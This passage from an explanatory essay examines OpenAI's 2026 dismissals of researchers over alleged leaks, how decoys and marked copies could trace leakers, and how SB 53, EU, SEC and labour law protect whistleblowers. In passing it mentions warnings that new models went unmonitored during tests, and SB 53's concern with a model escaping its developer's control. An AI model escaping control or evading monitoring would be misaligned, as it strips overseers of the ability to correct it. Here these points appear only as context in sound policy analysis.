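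Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss employees who share safety information. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

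Marked copies of the board memo might have helped with one of these allegations. If each reader had received different wording and the leaked text had matched someone else's copy, the researchers would have had evidence in their favour. A mark could not have settled the disputes about Korbak and Balesni. Both acknowledge sharing material with outsiders, but they and the company disagree about what they had permission to share.

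### An executive's email

Wang's case is the closest to a decoy alarm. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it because she could not do so herself, but IT failed to. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. She then clicked on a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

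OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or disputed this account. Even its stated reason for dismissing Wang is known only from her.

A log of the executive's mailbox would record that Wang's account opened the message, but the entry would look the same if she had been searching for secrets. A decoy email would have the same weakness. If the company had planted one in the executive's mailbox every week, and Wang had accidentally opened 1% of the messages meant for the executive, she would have had about a 41% chance of setting off an alarm within a year.

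Other records could be much more informative. IT tickets would show whether she had asked for her access to be removed, and the executive's messages would show when she reported the mistake. Investigators could also check how many sensitive messages she had opened and whether she had searched for any of them.

Suppose investigators thought, from the log entry alone, that an accident and deliberate snooping were equally likely. If 80% of people who open such a message by accident report it within minutes, and 5% of snoopers do so as a cover, a prompt report should reduce the probability of snooping to about 6%. The figure for snoopers can't be zero, since Robert Hanssen once reported his own break-in as a cover. A company that ignores or punishes prompt reports gives employees a reason to stay silent the next time.

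### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Pavel Izmailov had worked on AI reasoning, and Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028, a timetable he considered already public.

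He also believed that the document was not the main reason for his dismissal. He had earlier written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and given it to members of the board. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes his claim that the company told him it had dismissed him rather than warned him because of this memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

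A canary would have added almost nothing here. It could have proved whose copy the outside researchers had, but Aschenbrenner admitted sharing the document. He and OpenAI disagreed about whether the document contained a secret and which of the two documents had led to his dismissal.

### The claimed chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues argue that the dismissals are having a chilling effect at OpenAI, meaning that employees avoid things they are allowed to do because they fear punishment. They write that employees have to guess what the company permits if it can dismiss people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier. Wang said that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

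The three dismissed employees are in a good position to know what their former colleagues fear, but they also have reasons to portray their dismissals as harmful. They did not say how many employees had stopped raising concerns. OpenAI could point to its stated commitment to outside assessors. It said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with several, but those contracts would not show whether employees felt free to speak to the assessors.

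Similar complaints predate the 2026 dismissals. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He attributed it partly to the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams. If he was right, the dismissals may have worsened a reluctance that already existed.

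OpenAI could check the claim by comparing the number of internal safety reports and requests to consult outside experts before and after 1 October. It would have to allow for other causes, since the Hugging Face incident probably gave employees more to report. It could also use an anonymous survey to ask employees whether they had held back a concern and why. Studies of workplace monitoring and phishing tests suggest that fear of punishment can make people less likely to report mistakes, but they did not measure reports of danger.

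### What the law protects

Most private-sector employees in California work "at will", meaning that an employer can dismiss them on suspicion alone, as long as its reason is lawful. A company therefore doesn't need proof from a canary to dismiss a suspected leaker. Several laws limit the reasons it may act on, and a few also limit how it may look for the source of a leak.

| Law | Who is covered | What it protects | Does it restrict identifying the source? |
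|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company | Not expressly, but large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff and job applicants | Reports of breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, to the company or an authority, and sometimes to the public | Partly, because anyone handling a report must protect the reporter's identity |
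| US securities Rule 21F-17 | Anyone with information about a possible securities violation | Communication with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes, if the search impedes reporting |
| US trade-secret immunity | Any individual, including a contractor | Confidential disclosure to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | No, and it doesn't forbid dismissal either |
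| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, managers or independent contractors | Employees' joint efforts to improve pay and working conditions | Yes, if the employer spies on protected activity or appears to |

#### SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law closest to the OpenAI dispute. It covers companies that train the largest models. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

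The three researchers probably counted as covered employees under SB 53, given their work. But the act's list of protected recipients does not include journalists, private evaluators such as METR or researchers at other organisations. Even if the three had told Greenblatt about a genuine danger, the act would probably not have protected that conversation. It could protect warnings they gave to managers with authority over them.

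An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A marked copy can help the company if it shows that the employee separately leaked to a rival. It can also hurt the company, because it may prove that managers knew who had made the protected report.

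A broader California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or a manager. It also forbids retaliation against people the employer believes made such a report, so an employee whom a mark wrongly implicates can also have a claim. However, a developer would probably invoke the section's exception for employers enforcing the confidentiality of trade secrets.

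#### The European rules

The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, protecting them from August 2026. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so procedures and penalties vary. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, runs an anonymous reporting tool.

The directive protects more people and more kinds of disclosure than SB 53. An employee can report directly to an authority. They can go public if an authority has not acted within the required time (usually three months), or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. If the employer then penalizes the employee, it has to prove that it did so for a reason unrelated to the disclosure.

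Under the directive, staff who receive a report may not reveal the reporter's identity to anyone except the people authorised to handle it, unless the reporter consents or a legal exception applies. If a company's compliance office received an anonymous report with a marked document attached, passing the document to the security team to decode would risk breaking this rule. The directive does not generally ban tracing a leaked document, but it requires penalties for hindering reports, and a search intended to frighten reporters could count as hindering.

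Regulators can punish a search for an anonymous writer even if it fails. In 2016, Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The team failed, but British financial regulators fined Staley about £642,000 in 2018 for the attempt.

#### Securities law and trade secrets

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation. It can apply to private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones. It can cover a report about a dangerous model if, for example, the company has misled investors about the danger.

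In 2017, HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, paid $500,000 to settle SEC charges that included trying to identify a suspected whistleblower. The SEC can therefore charge an employer over such a search before the employer has dismissed anyone. The settlement also covered improper accounting and restrictive severance agreements, so the amount does not show how heavily the SEC weighed the search.

The Information reports that in an earlier complaint under securities law, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI agreements that let departing employees keep their vested shares only if they did not criticise the company. OpenAI has since dropped that policy and updated its rules on whistleblowing. The same article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

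Federal law already partly addresses that argument. Since 2016, people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, have been immune from liability under trade-secret law. The immunity does not cover unlawful access to the material. An employee who used a honeytoken password to break into a restricted folder could still face a claim for the break-in, even if they sent what they found to the attorney general.

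#### Discussion among employees

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and the protection can extend to what they tell reporters. The Act would more readily protect safety researchers who complained jointly that short deadlines forced them to work nights than a researcher who disclosed a model's secret design. Concerns about public safety are less clearly protected unless they relate to the employees' own interests at work.

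An employer also generally breaks the act if it spies on protected discussion or leads employees to believe that it is doing so. A developer that sent out marked copies of a memo about overtime to find out who was organising a complaint would be taking a large legal risk, even if it never punished anyone. Marking a file of model weights would not usually raise this problem.

### One marked report, four recipients

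Suppose a California developer sends 200 employees marked copies of a safety evaluation. The evaluation shows that safeguards against biological weapons fail in 12% of tests, although the company has publicly reported a much lower figure. A copy leaks, and its mark matches the copy sent to an evaluator on the safety team.

If the copy reaches a rival, the company has the most freedom to act. It can decode the mark, question the evaluator, suspend their access and dismiss them if they leaked it. It can also sue the evaluator and the rival, or refer the matter to the FBI. None of the laws above protects giving a competitor an advantage. The company still needs to find out who else had the copy. If it brings a trade-secret claim in bad faith, a court can make it pay the other side's legal fees.

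The same evaluator may have given a copy to a journalist for a very different reason, but American law gives that motive little weight. The company can usually trace the copy and dismiss the evaluator for breaching a confidentiality agreement, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press. Labour law might protect any part of the disclosure that concerned working conditions. EU law could protect the evaluator if they reasonably believed that the public faced an imminent danger, or if they had already waited for an authority to act.

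The company would find it much harder to make the journalist name the source. In 2006, a California appeals court refused to let Apple obtain the identities of people who had leaked product plans to news websites. With a marked copy, the company can read the mark in the published document without going to court. Even where marking copies is lawful, it therefore gives an employer a practical way around a protection for journalists' sources.

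If the report went to an outside evaluator, the company should first check the contract. If the contract let the evaluator see the full report, there was no leak. If it covered only a summary, the company can ask the evaluator to delete the full copy and can discipline the employee. Its case against the employee may be weak if managers had encouraged similar sharing, as Korbak and Balesni say happened at OpenAI. Some evaluators are government bodies. An employee could argue that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a federal authority under SB 53 because it is part of the Commerce Department, but the British AI Security Institute is not a federal authority.

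The company has the least freedom when the copy reaches a regulator. SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general if the evaluator reasonably believed that the company had misled the public about a catastrophic risk. The company can't dismiss, demote or threaten the evaluator for making the report, or use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it. SB 53 does not expressly forbid decoding the mark, but the company rarely has a good reason to do so, because it can correct the failed safeguards and answer the regulator without knowing who made the report. If the report also went to the SEC, trying to find the source could itself be a violation.

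The same employee may have sent the report to both a rival and the regulator. The company can then act on the leak to the rival, but it should expect to have to prove that it would have taken the same action if the employee had not gone to the regulator. Records showing that it punished earlier leaks to rivals in the same way would help.

The company may identify the employee before it knows who received the document. A beacon in the file could send an alert when an official opens it, exposing a confidential report before the regulator has replied. If the regulator shows the company a copy, a mark in it could also identify the employee. To avoid this, the company could have an outside lawyer keep the list matching marks to names. The lawyer would release a name only after finding out where the copy had gone, and would refuse if it had gone to a regulator.

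### When a regulator believes a decoy

Now suppose the report is a decoy. The company has invented an evaluation in which its model helped testers design a pathogen, and given the file a name that suggests managers suppressed it. A researcher finds the report, believes it and sends it to the attorney general.

The researcher is probably protected even though the report is false. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a danger, and the EU directive requires reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time of reporting. The company would struggle to call the belief unreasonable after designing the file to be convincing. It might instead try to punish the researcher for opening the file. The EU directive protects people from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. American courts have no single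 rule, but they often consider how an employee obtained a document and whether the employee needed it for the report.

Planting a false file also creates a legal risk for the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether a false file in an internal folder counts as a statement. The risk is much greater once the company knows that a regulator has the file, because confirming the invented results to protect the trap would mean lying to the authorities.

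The company would therefore have to reveal the decoy quickly, and the regulator would have good reason to doubt the explanation, because a company that had suppressed a dangerous result might also claim that the document was a canary. To support its claim, the company could deposit a description of every decoy with an outside lawyer before planting it, along with a checksum and a reliable timestamp. The regulator could then check that the company had not invented the explanation after the leak, but would still have to confirm that the decoy was not based on a real result.

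A decoy incident report could cause trouble even without a whistleblower. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A compliance officer who came across the decoy might report it in good faith. Officials could then spend days investigating an event that never happened, and might take the company's next report less seriously.

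A developer can avoid most of these problems by leaving safety claims out of its decoys. The contents can be random numbers or a notice that the file is a test. The name matters too, because an employee who saw a file called "Suppressed pathogen results" might report its existence without opening it. A name like "Checkpoint 450000" would give them nothing to report.
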